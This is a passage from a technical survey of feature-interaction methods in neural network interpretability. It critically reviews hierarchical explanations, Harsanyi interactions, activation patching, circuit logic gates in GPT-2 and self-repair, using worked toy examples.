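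| Phrase boundaries matter, not links | Compare pairs with equally many links, within a phrase and across its boundary |
| The stand-in changes some inputs more | Repeat the measurement with a second stand-in |

The first test is the most useful for studying syntax. If the correlation survived in sentences such as "Socrates asked the lamp beige questions", memorised phrases could hardly explain it. If the correlation disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because strange sentences might also disrupt the network's use of grammar.

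### What a correlation can contribute

Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only pairs, so it can't be compared with a complete grammatical tree, which would need scores for larger groups. They also acknowledge that it is only correlational, and suggest testing whether interactions predict the causal effects of changes to the model. Their wording is less careful where the title refers to how models "use" structure and where they describe syntax as encoded in the interactions, because a correlation doesn't establish either claim.

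Even with better controls, a correlation between interactions and grammatical links would not be enough to show that the network's representation of those links produces the interactions. The network could represent the links accurately for some other purpose while a separate process produces the interactions. A later section covers interventions that can test this.

A weak correlation doesn't show that a network doesn't use grammar, either. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the plural "keys" requires "are" rather than "is". A network could do this by having "keys" raise the logit of "are" by a fixed amount, regardless of the other words. It would then use a grammatical relationship without any interaction on the logit scale. Interaction scores measure only the non-additive part of grammatical processing, so BERT's mixed signs are compatible with extensive use of syntax.

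The design still has strengths. It works on ordinary text and recordings rather than a few constructed sentences, needs only the model's outputs, and can rule out simple hypotheses. For example, if position alone determined GPT-2's interactions, the correlations within groups should be close to zero and as often positive as negative. All 15 reported values are negative, which is hard to explain by chance, even though the groups share many sentences and so are not 15 independent tests.

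Correlational studies are most convincing when they contrast cases that differ in one relevant respect, as the comparison of strong and weak idioms is meant to do. They are also an easy way to decide where an intervention is worthwhile. An intervention study of syntax could start with word pairs that are grammatically linked, interact strongly in GPT-2 and do not form a familiar phrase, because memorised phrases are least likely to explain those interactions.

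## Building a hierarchy from single features to larger groups

A grammatical tree groups words into phrases of different lengths, so pair scores cover only part of it. To cover the rest, researchers arrange interactions in one of two kinds of hierarchy. The first lists effects by order, from single features to pairs, triples and larger groups. The second is a tree that merges features into larger groups until one group contains the whole input.

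### A list and a tree for the same phrase

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) uses the phrase "not very good", which a sentiment classifier rates as negative. In this example, "very" strengthens "good", and "not" then reverses "very good" as a whole.

| Words kept | Score | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
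| not, very | −1 | 0 |
| very, good | 3 | 1 |
| not, good | −2 | −3 |
| not, very, good | −3 | −2 |

The dividends of the single words and pairs in "not very good" add up to −1. Without a three-way interaction, that would be the phrase's score, which is higher than the −2 for "not good". The phrase actually scores −3, so the three-way dividend is −2. "Very" raises the score of "good" by 1 but lowers the score of "not good" by 1. Only the three-way dividend shows this reversal, because a network without a three-way interaction could have exactly the same dividends for single words and pairs.

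However, the list does not show which two words form a unit, because the dividend of −2 belongs equally to all three. In a tree that joins "very" and "good" first, the interaction inside the unit is 1, and the unit's interaction with "not" is −3 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −5. In a tree that joins "not" and "very" first, the two interactions are 0 and −4. The interactions in each tree add up to −4, which is the score of the full phrase minus the scores of its three words. Every tree divides this total among its merges, so a method needs another rule to choose between trees.

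### Growing a tree from single words

Singh and colleagues introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds a tree from the bottom up. ACD scores groups by contextual decomposition, which Saphra and Lopez applied to an LSTM, and extends that method to image networks. At each layer, the method splits the activations into a part β due to the group and a remainder γ. It applies the layer's weights to each part separately and divides the layer's constant term in proportion to the size of the two results. At a ReLU unit, β becomes ReLU(β), and γ becomes ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β). If β is 2 and γ is −3, the unit outputs 0, which splits into 2 and −2. The remainder therefore includes interactions between the group and the other features, and the group's score approximates the effect of the group alone.

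The tree then grows in four steps:

1. Score each word and put all the words in a queue, with the highest score first.
2. Take the groups at or near the top of the queue and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, and put the new group in the queue. Its priority is its own score minus the score of the group it extends.
4. Repeat until the tree includes the whole text.

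If ACD takes one group at a time from the toy scores, it starts with "good" (2), then forms "very good" (3 − 2 = 1), and adds the full phrase last (−3 − 3 = −6). The result depends on which class the scores describe. Scores for negative sentiment have the opposite signs, so ACD starts with "not" and forms "not very" before adding "good".

Singh and colleagues call the priority in step 3 an interaction score, but it includes the added word's own effect. Extending "very" to "very good" raises the score by 3, of which 2 comes from "good" alone. If a model only added up the effects of individual words, ACD would still build a tree, and the single-word scores would determine its shape.

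One of their trees helped to diagnose why an LSTM rated a negative film review as positive. The tree showed correct scores for "a great ensemble cast" (positive) and for a later phrase about not lifting the film "out of the ordinary" (negative). The error appeared only where the two phrases merged.

In an experiment on whether ACD helps people, eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class saw explanations of two networks and had to pick the more accurate network. The weaker network was a copy of the other with some of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 85.8% to 79.8%. For reviews, the students beat chance only with ACD and with plain contextual decomposition, which gives scores without a tree. The difference between these two was not significant, so the experiment does not show that the tree helped. For photographs, ACD was the only method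 that beat chance, but its lead over the others was not significant either (p-values of 0.07 to 0.15). The students ranked ACD as the method that most increased their trust in a network's predictions about review sentiment and photographs, though people can trust an explanation that is inaccurate.

### Dividing the text at its weakest points

The 2022 survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* lists ACD as a bottom-up method and HEDGE as a top-down one. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and cuts it into smaller and smaller spans. At each step, it measures the interaction between the two sides of every possible cut in every current span, then makes the cut with the weakest interaction. Splitting a text of n words into single words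 takes n − 1 cuts.

Chen and colleagues measure interactions with the Shapley interaction index, treating spans as the players. To save computation, they let only two neighbouring spans vary as context, which gives four contexts and at most 16 model runs per cut. HEDGE also scores each span individually by running the model on that span alone and subtracting the strongest rival class's output from the predicted class's output.

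In the toy phrase, the interaction has size 5 across the cut "not | very good" and size 4 across "not very | good". HEDGE therefore separates "very" from "good", although those two words interact more strongly than "not" and "very" do. The rule as printed picks the lowest signed score, not the score nearest zero, so a strongly negative interaction would count as weak. This doesn't affect the example, because both interactions are positive for the predicted class, "negative".

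Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse procedure, which repeatedly merges the neighbouring spans with the strongest interaction. For the review "a waste of good performance", this joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree, while HEDGE kept "waste of good" together. Chen and colleagues explain that the first merges compare many small spans, which makes the interaction estimates less accurate, and that early errors carry over into later merges. The two procedures can also differ without estimation error. In the toy phrase, whose scores are exact, merging the strongest neighbours first joins "very" with "good", while cutting at the weakest point separates them. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) also arranges word interactions in a tree.

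Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, using two collections of film reviews:

- **Deleting words.** Removing the 20% of words with the highest scores lowered BERT's probability for the predicted class by 0.479 on the shorter reviews, compared with 0.464 for the next best method. This test uses only the single words at the bottom of the tree, so it says nothing about how the tree groups them.
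- **Scattering a phrase.** They took the highest-scoring span and reinserted its words at random positions in the sentence. On the shorter reviews, this lowered the LSTM's probability by 0.020 for HEDGE's spans and 0.015 for ACD's. Scattering the words of any phrase disrupts a sentence, so the test also needs random spans of the same length.
- **Guessing the prediction.** Nine annotators saw the top phrase, of at most five words, for each of 100 reviews and guessed the LSTM's prediction. They were right for 89% of the reviews with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, a standard method for single words, and 68% with ACD.

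The HEDGE examples are more informative about grouping. In one positive review containing "never fails", HEDGE detected an interaction between the two words in BERT, which classified the review correctly, but not in the LSTM, which classified it wrongly. The missing interaction plausibly explains the LSTM's error, although a single review can't confirm it.

Both methods consider only spans of consecutive words. *PE* (2024), which presents a faster method, criticises HEDGE for neglecting interactions between words that are not adjacent. In the toy phrase, "not" and "good" interact most strongly, but neither method can group them without including "very".

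### Would any other tree do as well?

A greedy method, which makes the best available choice at each step, always returns a tree, so the tree alone is not evidence that the network groups words that way. If a network only added the effects of its words, every cut in HEDGE would have an interaction of zero. Small errors or ties would then determine where to cut, but the tree would look as orderly as any other. Five words in a fixed order have 14 possible binary trees, and ten words have 4,862.

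We can test a tree by using it to predict scores. One way is to fit a surrogate that contains only a constant, the single words and the larger groups in the tree. A better tree should explain more of the variance. These are the results for the eight scores of the toy phrase.

| Words joined first | R² |
|---|---|
| None (single words only) | 0.67 |
| not, very | 0.84 |
| very, good | 0.89 |
| not, good | 0.99 |

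Both trees made of unbroken spans clearly beat the additive surrogate, and they differ little from each other. An improvement over single words would therefore not show that a method had found the right tree. The best tree joins two words that are not neighbours, and it is not the grammatical one. For a real text, the researcher should measure R² on unseen masks and compare the method's tree with several others that have the same number of groups:

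- **Random trees.** Draw a few hundred random groupings of the same words in the same order, and report what share of them the method's tree beats.
- **Positional trees.** Split off the first word each time, split off the last word each time, or keep halving the text. English phrases often branch to the right, so splitting off the first word already recovers many grammatical phrases. A comparison with a parser's output needs this baseline most.
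- **Trees from an additive model.** Run the same algorithm on an additive surrogate of the network, with noise of a realistic size added to its outputs. Whatever this tree achieves comes from the algorithm and the single-word scores.

Singh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compared their trees with other explanation methods but not with any of these. This matters for one of Singh and colleagues' tests. They made tiny changes to images of handwritten digits that caused a network to misclassify them, ranked the pixels by when ACD added them to the tree, and compared the rankings before and after the change. Across five methods of making the changes, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76 with ACD, and between 0.13 and 0.26 when they built the tree from a simpler score. They conclude that the hierarchy captures fundamental features of the image, but a tree that always added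 pixels in the same fixed order would have a correlation of 1 and reveal nothing about the network.

### Do large interactions come with their subsets?

The effects listed by order can also form a hierarchy, in which large groups with strong effects tend to contain smaller groups with strong effects. ProxySPEX relies on this pattern to reduce the number of model runs, and Butler and colleagues measured it with the direct subset rate. This metric considers the groups with the k largest Fourier coefficients of the value function. For each group, it computes the share of the subsets formed by removing one feature that are also among the k largest, then averages these shares across groups. The empty group has no such subsets and counts as 1.

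The paper's example has four groups: the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty group scores 1. So do {1} and {2}, because removing their only feature leaves the empty group, which is on the list. {1, 3} scores 1/2, because removing feature 3 leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing feature 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The rate is the average score, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

Butler and colleagues applied SPEX, which doesn't assume a hierarchy, to 20 samples from two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every k they tried. They also used two other measures. The staircase rate counts a group if its features can be added in some order so that every intermediate group is on the list, and it was close to 100%. The strong hierarchy rate requires every subset to be on the list, and it fell somewhat as k grew. (In the example with four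 groups, these rates are 1 and 3/4.)

The sample may not be typical. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, but Kang and colleagues reported an average of only 0.76 for reviews of similar length. Either Butler's experiment used many more runs, or it favoured reviews that are easy to fit.

They also did not report the rate expected by chance, which can be high. Suppose the 100 largest coefficients belong to the empty group, 60 single features and 39 pairs. The empty group and the single features score 1 automatically. If the input has 70 features and the pairs are random, each feature in a pair has a 60/70 chance of being on the list, so the expected rate is 94%. With 300 features it is 69%. The paper's captioned images had 60 to 85 features, so a rate of 80% for them might not exceed chance. For a fair baseline, one would keep the number of groups of each size, reassign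 their features at random, and compute the rate only for pairs and larger groups.

The choice of Fourier coefficients also creates some of the hierarchy. The table compares an AND of two features with an exclusive or.

| Function | Dividends: x₁, x₂, pair | Fourier coefficients: x₁, x₂, pair |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |
| Exclusive or | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 0, −0.5 |

An AND of two features has a single non-zero dividend, for the pair, so its dividends show no hierarchy. Its Fourier coefficients are equally large for the pair, each single feature and the empty group, which gives a direct subset rate of 1. This happens because a Fourier coefficient averages over all masks, and each feature of an AND matters on average even though it does nothing alone. Likewise, an AND of five features has one non-zero dividend but 32 equally large Fourier coefficients. Exclusive or shows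 a hierarchy in its dividends but not in its Fourier coefficients.

This doesn't weaken the case for ProxySPEX as an estimator, because its boosted trees need single features that matter on average over the masks, which the Fourier coefficients measure. But a high rate doesn't show that the network builds large interactions out of smaller ones. A researcher can convert the coefficients to dividends without new runs and recalculate the rate. If the rate for dividends also exceeds chance, a few large ANDs can't be the whole explanation.

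### Sparse dividends as concepts

A related line of research uses the dividends, usually called Harsanyi interactions, and claims that a small number of them explains a network's output. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) calls the groups "causal patterns". It proves that if each group's weight is added only when the whole group is present, the dividends are the only weights that sum to the network's output on every masked input. This result holds for any table of scores, so it provides no evidence about neural networks.

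The empirical claim is that only a few dividends are large. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) counted a dividend as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one, and found only about 20 to 80 salient dividends per input. It acknowledged that no theory yet guaranteed that a group with a salient dividend represents a meaningful concept. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) calculated all 2ⁿ dividends for trained networks and also found that most were close to zero. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts in AI Models* (2023) set out to prove that sparse interactions usually emerge in well-trained networks.

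The algebra holds for any table of scores, but sparsity doesn't, since a random table has no small set of dominant dividends. Counting salient dividends is a weak test of sparsity because many small dividends can add up to a large total. Twelve features have 4,096 dividends. If 50 are salient and the others are each just below the threshold of 5% of the largest dividend, with random signs, the others typically add up to about three times the largest. A better test is to drop the small dividends and check how well the rest predict the masked outputs.

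Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, ran this test on language models and found that the top 3% to 5% of interactions closely matched the outputs. One of their example questions has 13 words, which can be masked in 8,192 ways and, by their count, produce 16,384 interactions. Even the top 3% would be 492 interactions.

Sparsity also depends on whether the interactions are defined as AND or OR. If a network responds when at least one of five words is present, its dividends are non-zero and equal in size for all 31 non-empty groups, but a single OR interaction describes the same behaviour. Qin and colleagues therefore divide each output into an AND part and an OR part, following an earlier method that chooses the division to make the interactions sparser, so some of the reported sparsity comes from that choice. To measure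 how much comes from training, one could apply the same procedure to an untrained network and compare the number of terms each network needs for the same R².

However sparse and accurate the list is, the word "causal" in "causal pattern" is justified only for the effect of masking the inputs.

### Interactions by size of context

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, sort interactions differently. They always measure pairs, and they use "order" for the number of other features present. In their terms, a high-order interaction is the joint effect of two features in a nearly complete input. For a pair i and j, the interaction of order m is the average pairwise difference over all contexts S with exactly m features:

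$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\big[v(S\cup ij)-v(S\cup i)-v(S\cup j)+v(S)\big].$$

In the toy game of the first section, "never" and "fails" have an interaction of 3 at m = 0 and 9 at m = 1, which the Shapley interaction index averages to 6.

To compare context sizes across a whole network, Deng and colleagues take the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾, average it over pairs and inputs, and divide by the mean over all m. For the toy game, this ratio is 0.67 at m = 0 and 1.33 at m = 1. They measured it in networks for images, text, three-dimensional shapes and tables. Plotted against context size, the ratio was typically U-shaped, with high values when less than 10% or more than 90% of the other features were present and low values near 50%. This shape appeared early in training and persisted. They conclude that networks have difficulty learning interactions in medium-sized contexts, and call this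 the interaction bottleneck.

Averaging alone could produce a similar curve. Deng and colleagues take the absolute value only after averaging the pairwise differences over all contexts of a given size. For a pair among 20 features, there is one context of size 0 and one of size 18, but 48,620 of size 9. Suppose the differences were equally large in every context but had random signs. The average at size 9 would be about 0.5% of their typical size, while nothing would cancel at sizes 0 and 18, so the curve would be U-shaped. Squaring the differences before averaging, as Archipelago's detector does, would show whether the interactions at medium sizes are weak or just vary in sign.

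Their proof involves the same effect. It considers how much each training step changes the interactions of order m, and assumes that the contributions from different contexts average to zero. The result is a learning strength proportional to

$$\frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}.$$

For 20 features, this formula gives a minimum at medium context sizes, but its value for the largest context is only 5% of its value for the empty one. Deng and colleagues report a close match with the measured curves after replacing n with a much smaller "effective" number of features, arguing that networks learn redundant features. Because this number can be adjusted, the match is weaker evidence for the formula than it would be with no adjustable parameters.

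They also trained networks to favour particular context sizes, which gives stronger evidence than measuring networks that are already trained. Networks that favoured small contexts generalised better and were more robust to adversarial changes, while those that favoured large contexts fitted the training data better. However, the extra training objective uses outputs on masked inputs, so training with masked inputs could explain part of the difference. A control network trained on the same masks without a preferred context size would test this.

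### Explaining sensitivity to prompts

Qin and colleagues used AND and OR interactions to study why language models change their answers when a prompt's wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed in details like capitalization and separators. The features were the words of the question and its options, and the value function was the log-odds of the correct answer. "Order" again means the number of features in the group.

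For each interaction that is salient under at least one of two templates, the relative change is the absolute difference between its two values divided by the average of their absolute values. In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" changed from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a relative change of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed from 0.5175 to −0.0594, a relative change of 2. A model's sensitivity score is the average relative change over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. It ranged from 1.268 for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to 1.752 for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

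Scores were lower for larger models, models fine-tuned on instructions and models with a dense architecture (one that uses all its parameters for every token), and when the prompt included worked examples. Interactions among few words were the most stable, and these four factors stabilised them further but had little effect on interactions among many words. Qin and colleagues found the same patterns with open-ended questions and paraphrased prompts, and changing the threshold for salience barely affected how the models ranked. They also report that even when a model's answer stayed the same, most of its salient interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved in size.

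They interpret this as hidden instability in the model's internal logic, but noise in the outputs could have the same effect. Dividends magnify such noise, especially for large groups. If a new template shifts each masked output independently by a small amount, a dividend typically changes by 2 times that amount for a pair and 32 times for a group of ten. Large groups would then look unstable even if no single output changed much.

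The score makes this worse, because any change of sign gives the maximum of 2, however small the values are. For a rough comparison, two unrelated sets of normally distributed numbers would score about 1.44 on average, or slightly more after dropping pairs where both values are small. The models' scores fall both above and below this. A better baseline would come from adding random shifts of the observed size to the outputs under one template and recalculating the interactions. Only instability beyond that baseline would be specific to large groups.

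The comparisons between models are better supported than the explanation, because the sensitivity score also correlates with how often a model changes its answer. The stability of small groups describes this robustness in more detail. Qin and colleagues call this stability a common mechanism, but they did not test whether stabilising those interactions alone made the answers more consistent.

### What a hierarchy predicts

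A hierarchy strengthens an explanation when it makes predictions that could fail. A list that stops at pairs predicts −1 for "not very good", which a single run of the model refutes. Under the tree that joins "very" and "good", the network treats "very good" as a unit with a score of 3. Another positive phrase with the same score, perhaps "excellent", should then interact with "not" in the same way, and "not excellent" should score about −3. The tree that joins "not" and "very" instead suggests that replacing "not very" with "hardly" should preserve the effect on "good", provided the two score the same alone. Testing both substitutions in many sentences would provide better evidence for one tree than its shape or its resemblance to a parse.

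Passing these tests would still not show how the network computes its answer. The tree joins "very" and "good" before adding "not", but a network that combines all three words in a single layer could give the same output, for every masked phrase and every substitution, as one that forms "very good" in an early layer and reverses it in a later one. Contextual decomposition follows the calculation through the layers, but the order of the merges in ACD comes from its queue, not from the order of the layers. If the network does compute "very good" first, some component should carry the strength of that phrase before "not" affects it. Replacing that component's activity with its activity on "slightly good" should then move the score of "not very good" towards that of "not slightly good".

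## Ablating and patching internal components together

Interventions inside the network, such as replacing its activity on "very good" with its activity on "slightly good", can use the same arithmetic as masking. The players are now components such as attention heads, layers or single units, and S is the set of components left intact.

In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Later components read this total, and its final value determines the logits. One component can therefore affect many later ones, and two components can have a joint effect even if neither reads the other's output.

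### Ablation and patching

Ablation disables a component by overwriting its activity with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with noise. Patching overwrites it with the component's activity on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one component's activity with the saved activity. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component's activity depends on the landmark and affects the answer.

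Most patching experiments use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a similar corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to find components necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to find components sufficient to restore it.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Patching uses activity from real text, whereas zero ablation substitutes a value that has no special meaning inside a network. Researchers can also ask a more precise question through their choice of corrupted prompt. For example, replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" reveals components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that only register that the answer is a country.

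### The two-by-two experiment

To test components A and B together, a researcher runs the model with neither intact, with only A intact, with only B intact, and with both intact. As for two words, the interaction is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), where v is the model's score with the components in parentheses intact. In the three simplest cases, the model scores 1 with both components intact and 0 with neither.

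| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noising A compares "both" with "B only", and denoising A compares "A only" with "neither". Subtracting the second effect from the first gives the interaction.

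Ablating one component at a time misses the OR case. Removing either A or B alone leaves the score at 1, so both look irrelevant, but removing both destroys the behaviour. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) found a nearly pure example in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. Ablating two units separately raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 0.0218 and 0.0064, while ablating both raised it by 2.04. When the study only partially suppressed the units, the excess over the sum of the separate effects fell from 2.01 to 0.05, so a joint effect also depends on the strength of the ablation.

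Noising a component leaves all the others on the clean prompt, while denoising it leaves them on the corrupted one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two effects of a single component differ by exactly its interaction with the rest of the network. It also bounds this interaction by a product of three factors: how much the component's activity changes between the prompts, how much the activity that bypasses it changes, and how curved the later computation is. Similar prompts therefore give small interactions. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of attention heads correlated at 0.996 on a grammatical task whose prompts differ in a single word, but at only about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation on one of those two tasks fell to 0.10.

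Many studies report the damage from each ablation instead of the remaining score. Joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages has the opposite sign to the interaction above, so it is +1 for OR and −1 for AND. Studies also label the same result differently. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, calls joint damage below the sum "redundancy". But an AND pair also produces this shortfall, because either ablation alone destroys the behaviour and the second does no further damage. *ApproxBrain* (2026) found that pattern between two neurons of a simulated walking circuit and describes it as dependence. Reporting all four scores avoids the ambiguity.

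Interactions are also harder to interpret when one component feeds another. Suppose A matters only because B uses its output, and B alone writes the answer. In a clean run, ablating A, B or both destroys the answer, which is the AND pattern. In a corrupted run, restoring A lets B compute the answer, and restoring B supplies it directly, which is the OR pattern. The interaction is +1 when starting from the clean run and −1 when starting from the corrupted run, so a study of components in different layers should state which run it started from.

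Whether two components appear to interact can depend on the output scale, as it does for words. Suppose the logit difference, the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, is −1 with neither component, −0.25 with either one alone and 0.5 with both. The components are additive on this scale. Accuracy counts an answer as right only when the difference is positive, so it is 0 with neither component, 0 with either one alone and 1 with both, which is an AND. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can also rise because a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit, so they recommend checking the separate logits as well.

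### Logic gates in GPT-2

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the three cases to search for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. It examines the connections, or edges, from several sender components to one receiver. The senders form an AND gate if the receiver needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up.

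Noising can't find a complete OR gate, because corrupting one sender leaves another clean one to activate the receiver. Denoising can't find a complete AND gate, because restoring one sender leaves another corrupted. Both find ADDER gates. How much of a gate each direction misses depends on the search method:

- **Greedy search** tests edges in turn and permanently removes any that seem unimportant. With noising, it removes the first sender of an OR gate and then finds that the last one has become essential, so the order of the tests determines which edge remains.
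- **Linear estimation** uses gradients to approximate the effect of each edge while all the others stay in place. It finds none of the senders in an OR gate.
- **Learned masks** give every edge an adjustable weight and favour small circuits. They keep one sender, because a second would make the circuit larger without improving its output.

Chen and colleagues run noising and denoising on every edge and combine the results. For greedy search and linear estimation, they add the two effects. For learned masks, they train one set of masks in each direction and average them, because the two objectives interfere when trained together. They label an edge AND if they find it only by noising, OR if they find it only by denoising, and ADDER if they find it by both.

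They tested the approach on GPT-2 small with one search method of each type and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. The greedy method was ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). There were three tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI).** After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".
- **Greater than.** After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", it should predict a number above 17.
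- **Agreement.** After "Many girls insulted", it should predict "themselves".

The combined circuits were more complete, meaning that removing them from the model damaged its performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size. This gain was largest for linear estimation. Combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by 127 with greedy search, 14.5 with linear estimation and 509.5 with learned masks.

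Faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's output) was about the same for combined and noising circuits, and lower for denoising circuits. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts this, because one working sender per OR gate is enough to reproduce the output. The exception was linear estimation, where the noising circuits lacked even that one sender and combining the methods clearly improved faithfulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, without a general gain in faithfulness, their contribution is mainly theoretical.

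The proportions of gates depended on the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, linear estimation found far fewer OR edges, and learned masks found mostly ADDER edges. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. These proportions can't be read as properties of GPT-2, partly because of how the edges are labelled. Chen and colleagues give the noising and denoising circuits equal or nearly equal numbers of edges. If two circuits are the same size, each has the same number of edges that the other lacks, so comparing them gives equal numbers of AND and OR edges whatever the network does. The combined circuit may leave out some of these edges, so its proportions can differ, but the nearly equal AND and OR counts under greedy search may still come from matching the circuits' sizes.

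In the IOI circuit, AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, a head that continues repeated patterns needed one head that detects a repeated word and another that attends to the previous word. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. This matches the idea that AND gates combine necessary steps and OR gates contain backups, though the evidence comes from inspecting one circuit.

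### Does every circuit consist of these gates?

Chen and colleagues state that, by their definition, any circuit is a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. The definition describes these three gates but doesn't prove that there are no others. If contributions are positive, restoring a sender to any of the three cannot lower the receiver's output. But real networks contain heads that lower the score of the correct answer, and one component can switch another off. An exclusive or, which scores 0 with neither sender restored, 1 with either one alone and 0 with both, has an interaction of −2 and fits none of the three gates.

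Allowing negative weights would remove the restriction, since A + B − 2·(A AND B) reproduces the exclusive or. But, as with dividends, any table of scores has such a decomposition, so we learn nothing specific about the network from finding one.

Intermediate cases are probably more common than pure gates. Suppose the four scores are 0, 0.9, 0.3 and 1, which gives an interaction of −0.2. Noising and denoising A have effects of 0.7 and 0.9, while noising and denoising B have effects of 0.1 and 0.3. With a minimum effect threshold of 0.2, A is classified as an ADDER edge and B as an OR edge, although they belong to the same pair. With a threshold of 0.05, both are ADDER edges.

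Chen and colleagues checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. These results suggest that the labels describe typical behaviour reasonably well. For individual pairs, the measured interaction is more informative than a label because it preserves intermediate cases.

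### Attention heads in a Llama model

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX, their tree-based algorithm from the section on estimation, to measure interactions among many heads at once. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 231 multiple-choice US history questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They examined three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), so each experiment had 96 heads as features.

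For each group, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads, zeroed the outputs of the other heads in the group, and measured accuracy on the first 120 questions. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds, so all 5,000 took roughly two and a half hours. They then used the fitted surrogate to choose which heads to keep and tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions.

At every level of pruning tested, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by the LASSO, which ignores interactions, and than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. This is useful evidence because it checks the surrogate's choices on new questions. But the test set has only 111 questions, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and small differences would need confirmation on more questions.

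Interactions accounted for more of the surrogate's variance in deeper layers. The increase was greatest for interactions within a layer, even though two-thirds of the possible pairs in a group join heads from different layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't receive each other's output, so their interactions must arise later in the model or in the scoring.

The ablation method may also create some of these interactions. After zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues multiplied the layer's attention output by the number of heads divided by the number kept. With 16 heads kept, the factor is 2. Removing one more raises it to 2.13, so each remaining head in that layer contributes about 7% more. This rescaling can make heads in the same layer appear to interact even if they don't in the original network. It applies at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase in deeper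 layers. Repeating the experiment without rescaling would measure its effect. Using accuracy as the metric could also produce interactions, as in the additive example above, and replacing it with the logit difference would test this.

### Self-repair

The best-known backup components come from the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the correct name's logit exceeds its rival's by 2.57 on average, and that ablating all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for much of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

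When a component is ablated, other components sometimes compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair when they ablated whole attention layers (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so could teach it to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its output directly adds to the logit of the correct next token. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Using a million tokens for some models and fewer for others, they found self-repair across several model families and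 sizes, especially for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the model overcompensated and predicted the correct token more strongly after the ablation than before.

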